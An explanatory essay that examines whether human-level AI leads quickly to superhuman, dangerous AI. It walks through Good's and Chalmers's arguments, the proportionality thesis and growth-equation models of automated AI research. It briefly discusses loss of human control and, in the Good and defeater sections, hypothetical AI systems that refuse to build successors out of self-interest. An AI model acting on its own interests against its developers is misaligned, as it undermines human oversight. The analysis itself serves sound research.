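# The intelligence explosion and the inference from human-level AI to dangerous AI

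## The claim and the terms it depends on

An intelligence explosion, in the broad sense, is an AI-driven speed-up of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea supports the common inference that if human-level AI exists, superhuman and dangerous AI will follow soon. Here, human-level AI means AI that matches capable people across most intellectual work, and superhuman AI means AI that is far better than the best people across most of that work. The usual argument for getting from one to the other is that designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine that can do it could build a better machine, which could build a better one again. The mathematician I. J. Good published an argument of this kind in 1965.

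Many specialists take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to one. Saying that it could happen is weaker than saying that it will, and most of the dispute is about how likely it is.

### Four links

The inference rests on four claims, and each of them can fail while the others hold.

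1. **Human-level AI can do AI research.** If "human-level" covers most intellectual work, this is nearly true by definition, because AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. But "most" leaves room for gaps, and a company still needs people for whatever tasks fall into them. Cost matters too: AI that did a researcher's job at ten times a researcher's salary would change little at first.

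2. **The resulting feedback outruns what slows it.** Better AI does more research, and more research yields better AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of several AI companies, name four frictions that push the other way. Good ideas get harder to find. Experiments use up computing power, and training uses up data. Some tasks may resist automation. And some steps take time whoever performs them, such as a training run of three months or more.

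3. **The gains are large, general and quick.** An acceleration might stop after a modest improvement, or stay inside programming and mathematics, or take decades. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a case in which AI gets steadily faster at improving algorithms while the abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind.

4. **The resulting systems are dangerous.** Chan and colleagues give three reasons to think so. Society would have less time to prepare for each new ability. People who no longer do the research would lose both the opportunity and the expertise to catch its mistakes, and might lose control of the systems altogether. And a government or company far ahead of its rivals could escape the checks that now hold it back. Much of this danger comes from speed, so the same systems arriving over thirty years would pose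 a smaller threat than if they arrived over two.

Refuting one of these claims defeats the argument, but its conclusion could still be true. Companies might reach superhuman AI through human research and more hardware, with negligible feedback. AI well short of superhuman can also do great harm if people misuse it.

### Why the date of human-level AI is a separate question

The inference is a conditional, so it can be true even if human-level AI is far off. An engineer can be right that a valley will flood if its dam breaks, even if the dam will stand for a century. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2070 can accept the inference, and someone who thinks it has already arrived can reject it. Evidence that AI still fails at some ordinary task is useful for estimating when human-level AI will arrive, but is of very little help in predicting what would happen afterwards.

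Feedback can begin before AI reaches the human level, because AI that does part of the research may already speed up the rest. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with most of the acceleration. If that is right, some of the feedback that people expect after human-level AI has already begun and is helping to produce it.

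### What it would mean for human-level AI to exist

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In September 2026, just after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Whether Brockman and Huang were right depends on which of several thresholds "AGI" refers to.

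The lowest threshold is a capable general assistant, a single system that can attempt almost anything a person asks of it in words. AI passed this threshold years ago. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser also distinguishes generality from ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

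A higher threshold is AI that matches experts in most intellectual work. OpenAI's 2018 charter goes slightly further and describes highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, as 吴 (2026) explains in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese-language comparison of company definitions. GPT-6 Astra's results in September were too uneven to meet either threshold. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks. As of December 2026, AI can fairly be said to have reached expert level or better in mathematics and much of programming, but not across most intellectual work.

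Even on a single test, a system's score can depend on the software used to run it. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The lower score is closer to a measure of the model alone. The higher score is arguably more relevant to the inference, because a company automating its research would use whatever software, or combination of models, worked best.

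The third threshold is full automation of AI research, the point at which AI can do every task of an AI company's researchers and engineers at least as well as they can, at no greater cost. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar definition, and add that a company could reach this point and still employ researchers because of regulation or slow adoption. No company has reached it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says "We are not there yet" and reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve. Full automation may be close, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data that makes near-full automation plausible by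 the end of 2027.

The argument from self-improvement requires AI that can do all or nearly all AI research, but not AI that matches experts in every field. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is almost entirely digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies understand best. In that case, the feedback loop would begin before AI reached human level in general, and human-level AI would be one of its early results.

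Another version of the inference doesn't rely on self-improvement. It holds that whatever raised AI to the level of human experts (more hardware, more data, the labor of human researchers) will also raise it above that level, because nothing special happens there to stop it. This version does require AI to match experts across most fields. A capable general assistant isn't enough for either version. If it were, superhuman AI should have followed "soon" after 2023 and would now be overdue. So anyone who concludes from an announcement like Brockman's that superhuman AI is close has to show which threshold AI has crossed.

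### How companies build and improve AI models

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Engineers set the weights in two stages, which Kaplan (2026) outlines in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text, and a quantity called loss measures how bad its predictions are. In reinforcement learning, the second stage, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

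A company improves its AI mainly by training a successor or by training the existing model further. The term "self-improvement" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests a program rewriting itself as it runs. Anthropic divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, keep the machines working and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. A typical experiment changes one thing, such as the mix of data or the structure of the network, and tests the change on a small model before anyone tries it on a large one.

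All of this consumes computing power, or compute, which has three uses. Training compute produces the final model, experimental compute tests ideas along the way, and inference compute runs finished models, whether for customers or for the company's own research. Experiments take a large share of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. *AI scaling*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. A company with a given stock of chips has to divide them among the three uses, so running more automated researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments.

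Inference compute would also turn one good AI researcher into a workforce. Training a human expert takes decades and yields one expert, whereas a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day. Models have used about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. From these figures, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 × 10⁷, or twenty million, researchers, allowing for an error of about ten times in either direction. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models. It also doesn't measure how much the researchers would achieve, since twenty million of them may get in one another's way or have to wait for the same chips.

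AI can improve through hardware, meaning more and better chips, or through software, meaning better algorithms, data, code and working methods. The usual measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model to a given level of ability takes half as much computation. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Chan and colleagues use a faster rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, or about sixfold a year. They take it from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests of ability into one scale. Estimates of software progress therefore depend heavily on what one measures.

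Most of the debate concerns the software route because its feedback is much faster. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost as soon as training ends, while new chip factories and data centers take years to build. The standard question is therefore whether software alone could produce an explosion if the stock of hardware stayed the same. The hardware route also remains open. AI already helps to design chips, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more of them. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their fuller model, though they expect it to work more slowly.

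### Four terms that writers run together

| Term | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones | Whether progress speeds up or slows down |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up although human researchers and computing hardware stay fixed | How sharp the acceleration is and how long it lasts |
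| Intelligence explosion | An AI-driven speed-up compresses years of advances into months or less | How far the advances go and which abilities they reach |
| Finite-time singularity | In a model, growth reaches infinity at a definite date | What real limits would do before that date |

To illustrate the differences, suppose AI does all AI research, hardware stays fixed, and the quality of AI software doubles in the first 12 months. If the next doubling takes 15 months and the one after that 19, this is recursive self-improvement, but it is slowing down.

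Suppose instead that the doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on, with the *n*th taking 12/*n* months. Progress accelerates without new people or chips. The twelfth doubling begins about three years in and takes one month, the same progress that took a year at the original pace. Most people would call that an explosion. Yet the total time for all the doublings has no upper bound, so the model never reaches infinity.

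If each doubling takes half as long as the one before (12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on), infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months, so the model reaches infinity in a finite time. This is a finite-time singularity. The approach to one can still be gradual. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the model reaches infinity after ten years, but after five years progress is only twice as fast as at the start.

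No real system becomes infinitely capable, and Chan and colleagues say that physical and computational limits must end any acceleration. The singularity is a property of the equations and a useful sign of runaway growth in the model. Self-sustaining acceleration is closer to something measurable. Chan and colleagues treat it as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but it is not sufficient, since an acceleration can be mild or brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model-building much more than others, and they show how this could produce a "growth spurt" that stalls once the parts AI helps less with limit overall progress.

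The literature does not use these terms consistently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months. An economist who doubts the first and a computer scientist who expects the second may not disagree. "Recursive self-improvement" is used even more loosely. In May 2026 Semafor reported that it might already be underway, with AI helping to design AI. A month later Anthropic said it had not reached recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI designing and developing its successor with full autonomy. In the loosest usage, the term covers almost any technology, including computer chips, since engineers use old chips to design new ones.

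The most important confusion is between fully automating AI research and accelerating its progress. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite that sentence as an example of assuming that full automation is enough to produce acceleration. In their models, progress can slow down even after AI takes over all AI research, if each improvement makes the next one hard enough to find.

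## Good's and Chalmers's arguments, premise by premise

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument that Good drew from this definition takes up two sentences. Written out as steps, it runs:

1. Suppose that an ultraintelligent machine exists.
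2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine is therefore better than any person at designing machines.
4. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can design a better one, which can design a better one again, and the result is an intelligence explosion.

Good's word "unquestionably" belongs to step 5. The first three steps are safe, because step 3 follows from the definition. The argument for step 4 is that if people designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their best work, which is the machine itself. This assumes that a better machine is possible and that the machine can outdo the whole team that built it, although Good's definition compares it only with individuals. Outdoing the team looks easier now than in 1965, since a company with one such machine could run thousands of copies.

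Step 5 assumes even more. Every machine in the series has to be a better designer than the one before it, and the improvements must not shrink so fast that they add up to very little. Each improvement also can't take much longer than the last, or progress would be too slow to count as an explosion. Finally, a machine that could design its successor has to do it. Good considered only this last condition. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to be out of a job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

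Good's argument also begins with a machine already far above the human level, so it does not support the inference from human-level AI. In 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". This guess is his only support for the step from human-level to superhuman AI, and he gave no reason for the figure.

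Good also left open whether the explosion would be dangerous. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought human survival depended on building one early, but also that its effect on the world would be enormous and could be good or bad.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quoted Good's argument without the condition about docility and then rebuilt it more carefully. The new version uses three levels of ability. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. There are three premises:

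1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).

The conclusion is that AI++ will exist "before too long", absent defeaters. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed.

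Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters". Chalmers thinks "soon after" could also reasonably mean "within years", and notes that some people would expect the last step to take days. The longer spans make the premises easier to defend but make the conclusion weaker than the popular inference. Two steps of thirty years each would be consistent with the argument and would give society sixty years to adapt.

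Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with two arguments. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Some commentators doubted the argument from evolution. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, even if this happens on only one planet in a billion, so their existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. But the inference from human-level AI to dangerous AI takes human-level AI as given, so only the extension and amplification premises matter to it.

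### From AI to AI+

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning a method of building AI that is easy to improve and that yields more intelligent systems when improved. The step can't depend on the AI improving itself, because an AI only as capable as an average person couldn't do AI research. Chalmers argues that AI will come from an extendible method, that people will soon be able to extend it, and that the extended method will produce AI+. He treats the second and third claims as following from the definition of an extendible method.

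Biological reproduction, the standard method of producing intelligence, is not extendible because, as Chalmers points out, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain, isn't extendible either, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Emulated brains might still speed up the search for an extendible method, for instance by running on faster hardware. Chalmers expects ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution (breeding programs by variation and selection) to be extendible.

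This claim has more support now than it had in 2010. The leading AI systems of 2026 come from machine learning, and engineers have improved the method year after year. For example, the computation needed to match GPT-2 has fallen steeply. But the rest of the argument doesn't follow from the definition as easily as Chalmers suggests. Improving a system of average intelligence yields one that is above average, but AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent person alive. An extendible method could stop yielding improvements before reaching that level. The gap is smaller if "human-level" means matching experts, so the step is more secure for higher thresholds of human-level AI.

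The AI researcher Drew McDermott denied that an extendible method need exist. According to Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, which opens a journal symposium on Chalmers's article, McDermott argued in part that direct programming may not be extendible, that artificial evolution is not, and that progress in hardware depends on unpredictable breakthroughs. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, went further and stated a theorem that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, the theorem seems to rule out extendible methods.

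Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon answered that the theorem concerns a different kind of extendibility from the one an intelligence explosion requires. In McDermott's formal version, each improved program has to solve every problem in a certain class in polynomial time. AI+ only has to do better than people, who can't do that either. For example, nobody knows a method for finding the shortest route through several hundred cities that is always both fast and exact. A program that consistently found shorter routes than any human planner would be superhuman at the task even if it often missed the shortest. The theorem can therefore be true without counting against the extension premise.

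In a 2012 reply, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers added that the extension premise requires only a small, finite improvement, so a method that eventually runs out is enough. The amplification premise doesn't rely on extendible methods, because Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods.

An opponent could still argue that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that they can't build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers can't exclude either possibility but finds both implausible, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, so a machine in that class could still be much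 more intelligent than Einstein.

### From AI+ to AI++

Chalmers uses Good's reasoning to defend the amplification premise, setting it out as a chain of machines. The first AI+ system is AI₁, and its creator, human or artificial, is AI₀. The gap in intelligence between them is δ (delta), which can be a ratio such as 10%. AI₂ is a system that AI₁ creates and that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ. AI₃ exceeds AI₂ by at least δ, and so on. If every system creates the next, intelligence eventually passes any given level. At 10% a generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

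The chain continues only if each system can create the next. To show this, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A system that is 10% more intelligent than its creator can then design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than anything its creator could design. Since the creator designed the system, this successor must be at least 10% more intelligent than the system.

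Suppose instead that only half of each gain in intelligence carries over to the next design. AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its human creators, but its best design is only 5% better than theirs. The resulting machine is only 5% more intelligent than AI₁, so it can improve on AI₁'s best design by just 2.5%. The table compares this case, which uses Chalmers's percentages for diminishing returns, with two others, setting the human level at 100.

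| Share of each gain that carries over | 1st machine | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | 259 | None |
| Nine tenths | 110 | 119.9 | 129.6 | 188 | About 265 |
| Half | 110 | 115.5 | 118.4 | 121.3 | About 121.4 |

In the bottom row, every machine is more intelligent than its creator, but none ever reaches 122, no matter how many generations there are. The premise that each machine can build a better one is therefore not enough for an explosion. Returns also diminish in the middle row, but the ceiling there is more than two and a half times the human level, so diminishing returns don't guarantee a ceiling close to the human level. Whether a machine at the middle row's ceiling would be superhuman in any worrying sense depends on what the numbers measure.

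By Chalmers's definitions, the bottom row contains no AI₂, because the second improvement is smaller than δ. Chalmers excludes such a case with the premise that each system in the chain will create the next, absent defeaters. McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit, and Chalmers replied that the definitions set a minimum size for every increase. The reply is logically correct, but a definition can't guarantee that anything will satisfy it. McDermott could restate the objection as a doubt about whether AI₂ will ever exist, and only the proportionality thesis answers that doubt.

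The positive case for the thesis is thin. Chalmers observes that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is that Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing important. This shows that some inventions require an exceptional mind, but not that the hundredth improvement to an invention comes as readily as the first, which the chain requires. Chalmers also suggests that designers are less likely to get stuck because they can leap to a promising region of possible minds without improving by small steps. That helps them avoid dead ends, but it doesn't help if improvements become harder to find. In the symposium, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued, in Awret's summary, that higher intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability.

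As a fallback, Chalmers argues that even if gains in intelligence diminish, a moderate gain combined with a great increase in speed would have some of the same effects. Chalmers later imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. It would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. The fallback is plausible, but relying on it means giving up the amplification premise as stated, since Chalmers had stipulated that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence.

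The word "soon" also depends on speed, because the chain of machines does not specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations might take a year or a thousand years. Chalmers therefore adds the assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a related idea, the speed explosion, in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky stated it briefly in 1996. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the workers are machines that run on the new computers, then each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite after four years, a finite-time singularity. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop this. A more practical problem is that the idea treats design as pure thinking, although new computers also require chip factories, and machines that think a thousand times faster do not get those built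 a thousand times faster.

### Whether "intelligence" means anything here

The argument assumes a scale on which one system can be 10% more intelligent than another. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk in New York, complained that Chalmers had defined neither the three levels nor intelligence. The published article defines the levels by comparison with people and mice, but the comparison still depends on a measure of intelligence that nobody has.

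Chalmers concedes that this matters. If the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. The scores 100, 110 and 121 rise by a steady 10%, but their logarithms, 2.00, 2.04 and 2.08, rise by shrinking percentages, even though the machines are the same. Chalmers responds by allowing only scales that agree well with intuition. But nobody can tell by intuition whether a 10% gain is followed by another of 10% or by one of 9%, and the table shows how much can depend on that difference. This is a better version of Pigliucci's complaint, and it also applies to I. J. Good's argument.

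Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. Let G be some specific ability, such as programming, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can give to a machine it creates. G is self-amplifying if people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, and if raising G by some proportion always raises G′ by at least that proportion. Then G explodes, absent defeaters. Let H be an ability that people care about for its own sake, such as scientific reasoning. If a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H, H explodes too.

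This removes the vague term, but it turns the proportionality thesis into a claim about one measurable skill, which someone could test and find false. The link between G and H also becomes a separate claim, and Chalmers calls the extent of such correlations an open question. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher in the symposium, objected that any measure people devise will be biased towards human concerns. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. His reply seems right, and in any case a biased measure gives no reason to reject a particular premise.

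### Whether the argument proves too much

The philosopher Jesse Prinz used Nick Bostrom's simulation argument to argue that the case for a future intelligence explosion undermines itself. According to Bostrom's argument, advanced civilizations would run so many simulated worlds that most beings like us would live in one. Prinz reasoned that if an intelligence explosion is likely, it has probably happened already, and we are simulated creatures of the superintelligence it produced. He added that our creators would probably destroy us before we built anything able to threaten them. Awret describes the result as a dilemma in which either the singularity is already here or it will never come.

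Chalmers had some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but not with Prinz's use of it. Superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, unwatched, and collect the statistics at the end, much as scientists leave programs running overnight. An unwatched simulation would pose little danger to its creators, so they would have little reason to shut it down. Even if Prinz is right, the extension and amplification premises are unaffected, because the catastrophe he predicts is one of Chalmers's defeaters.

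A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks, at Berkeley, offered a better argument of this kind. Let a superteacher be someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The parody copies Good's argument almost word for word and reaches an absurd conclusion, so the form of Good's argument is not enough to establish its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that the parody may fail because we have no way to produce a superteacher, or because the brain's limited capacity may prevent a teacher who is 10% better from producing pupils who teach 10% better. Both replies concern facts about teaching, so a defender of the intelligence explosion has to show that the facts about designing AI are different. They may well be, since engineers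 can give a machine more memory or a new structure, which no teacher can do for a pupil.

The economist Robin Hanson made almost the opposite complaint, that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting. He argued that average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and culture and the economy develop too, so ordinary growth would eventually reach AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered that three points a decade is only 90 points in three centuries, which might reach AI+ but would fall far short of the gap between a person and a mouse. Much of the argument's interest therefore depends on its time limits.

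### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers sorts defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and resource shortages, and motivational ones, in which people or machines don't want to create a successor or someone stops them. An AI+ system might decide that creating something more intelligent than itself was against its own interests, or governments might prohibit the work. When Chalmers discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because it would make it more likely that a foreign power succeeded first. Chalmers still considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind.

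Pigliucci objected that a claim hedged in this way amounts to saying that something will happen unless something stops it. That would be fair if every obstacle counted as a defeater, but Chalmers limits the term to things that keep an existing ability from being used. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because if each generation improves on the last by too little, the ability itself is missing and the amplification premise is false.

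Chalmers admits in a footnote that, for resources, it is hard to distinguish lacking an ability from being prevented from using it. Suppose that automated researchers have excellent ideas but lack the chips to test them. The argument survives if we say that they have the ability to build a better system but circumstances prevent them from using it, whereas the premise fails if we say that they lack the ability. Either way, a permanent shortage of chips is a reason to think that superhuman AI will not follow human-level AI.

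### What follows if the premises are true

Anyone who grants the extension and amplification premises has to accept that AI far beyond human ability (AI++) will follow human-level AI within decades, unless a disaster, a shortage or a decision prevents it. This conclusion is remarkable, but it doesn't imply that AI++ would be dangerous. Chalmers lists both the end of disease and poverty and the end of the human race as possible results, and leaves open which is more likely. The conclusion also doesn't establish how likely AI++ is. Someone could accept every premise but consider AI++ unlikely because they expect governments to forbid the last steps.

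Logic and definitions establish only that a chain of sufficiently large improvements leads to superintelligence. The arguments also depend on empirical questions: whether the methods that produce human-level AI keep working above that level, whether better AI researchers get proportionately better results, how long each generation takes, and whether other abilities rise along with skill at AI research. The likelihood of defeaters depends on politics and industry as much as on AI.

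In 2012 Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it. Philosophers have since addressed it. David Thorstad argues that improvements become harder to find as research proceeds. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent skeptics co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, is about half empirical. To study the thesis empirically, researchers must replace "intelligence" with something they can measure, such as algorithmic efficiency.

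## Self-improvement as a growth equation

Chalmers's chain of machines continues only if each gain in design ability is large enough to produce the next. Economists have studied a similar question about research in general, where every discovery adds to knowledge but also leaves fewer easy discoveries to make. AI researchers have borrowed the equation economists use, which replaces "intelligence" with a quantity that is measurable in principle and gives an exact condition for progress to speed up.

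### Research effort and the difficulty of new ideas

The equation comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. Chan and colleagues use it in this form, where ^ marks a power:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising at a given moment. E is research effort, meaning the amount of effective research labor. The Greek letters λ (lambda) and β (beta) stand for constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the proportional gain per month or per year:

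growth rate = E^λ / A^β

The constant λ measures the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, doubling effort raises the growth rate by less, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The constant β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate, unless effort rises to compensate. A fixed team of human researchers would therefore keep improving the software forever, but by a smaller percentage each year.

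To keep software quality growing at a steady rate, research effort has to rise along with it. Each doubling of quality divides the growth rate by 2^β, and each doubling of effort multiplies it by 2^λ, so one doubling of effort makes up for λ/β doublings of quality. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is 2, quality can double twice for every doubling of effort without growth slowing. If r is one half, effort has to double twice for each doubling of quality. Cunningham and colleagues show that when both quantities grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can try to estimate it from the historical record.

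### What full automation changes

As long as people do the research, effort depends on hiring. After full automation of AI research, it depends on the software itself. Chan and colleagues consider two ways in which this could work. If better software means cheaper software, a company that halves the computation each automated researcher needs can run twice as many on the same chips. If better software means more capable researchers, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, and they admit that this assumption is questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting kA for E gives:

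dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant equal to k^λ. Progress now accelerates if and only if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1.

| Returns to research effort | Growth rate as software improves | Time for each doubling | Long-run path in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | Falls | Longer than the last | Growth without limit, but ever slower |
| r equal to 1 | Stays the same | The same | Exponential growth |
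| r above 1 | Rises | Shorter than the last | Infinity at a definite date |

This is because doubling software quality now also doubles research effort. If r is above 1, the extra effort is more than enough to produce the next doubling at the old pace, so progress speeds up, whereas if r is below 1, the extra effort is not enough and progress slows.

Even in the slowing case, software quality eventually passes any given level. By contrast, when half of each gain carried over to the next machine, intelligence never reached 122. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) attributes the absence of a ceiling to the equation's simple form, and notes that more flexible equations easily produce one. So the model can't be evidence that improvement has no limit, because its form rules one out.

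The step E = kA is more questionable than the algebra around it. When A measures efficiency, as it does in much of this work, the equation describes growth in the number of researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labor explosion. He thinks the equation may understate what could happen, since the automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

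*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that the standard equation lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead uses separate returns for the efficiency of AI and the range of research tasks it can do, and progress accelerates only if the smaller of the two is above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress, while widening the range of tasks without improving efficiency leaves fewer chips for each task.

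Chan and colleagues also doubt that a crowd of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, but they treat this as a reason r might be higher than existing estimates, because gains in capability would then be worth more than they are in the equation. They may be right, but progress may still stall if efficiency doesn't keep up.

### A worked example

For illustration, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. These values give r = 1.39. Because λ − β = 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6.

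The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the nine periods:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The table compares this case with a slowing one, in which λ = 0.81 and β = 1.01, so r = 0.80. The slowing case is the author's own calculation, using a value chosen for contrast rather than taken from any estimate. In the slowing case, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. All figures are in months.

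| Doubling | r = 1.39: length | r = 1.39: total so far | r = 0.80: length | r = 0.80: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 10.3 | 49.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

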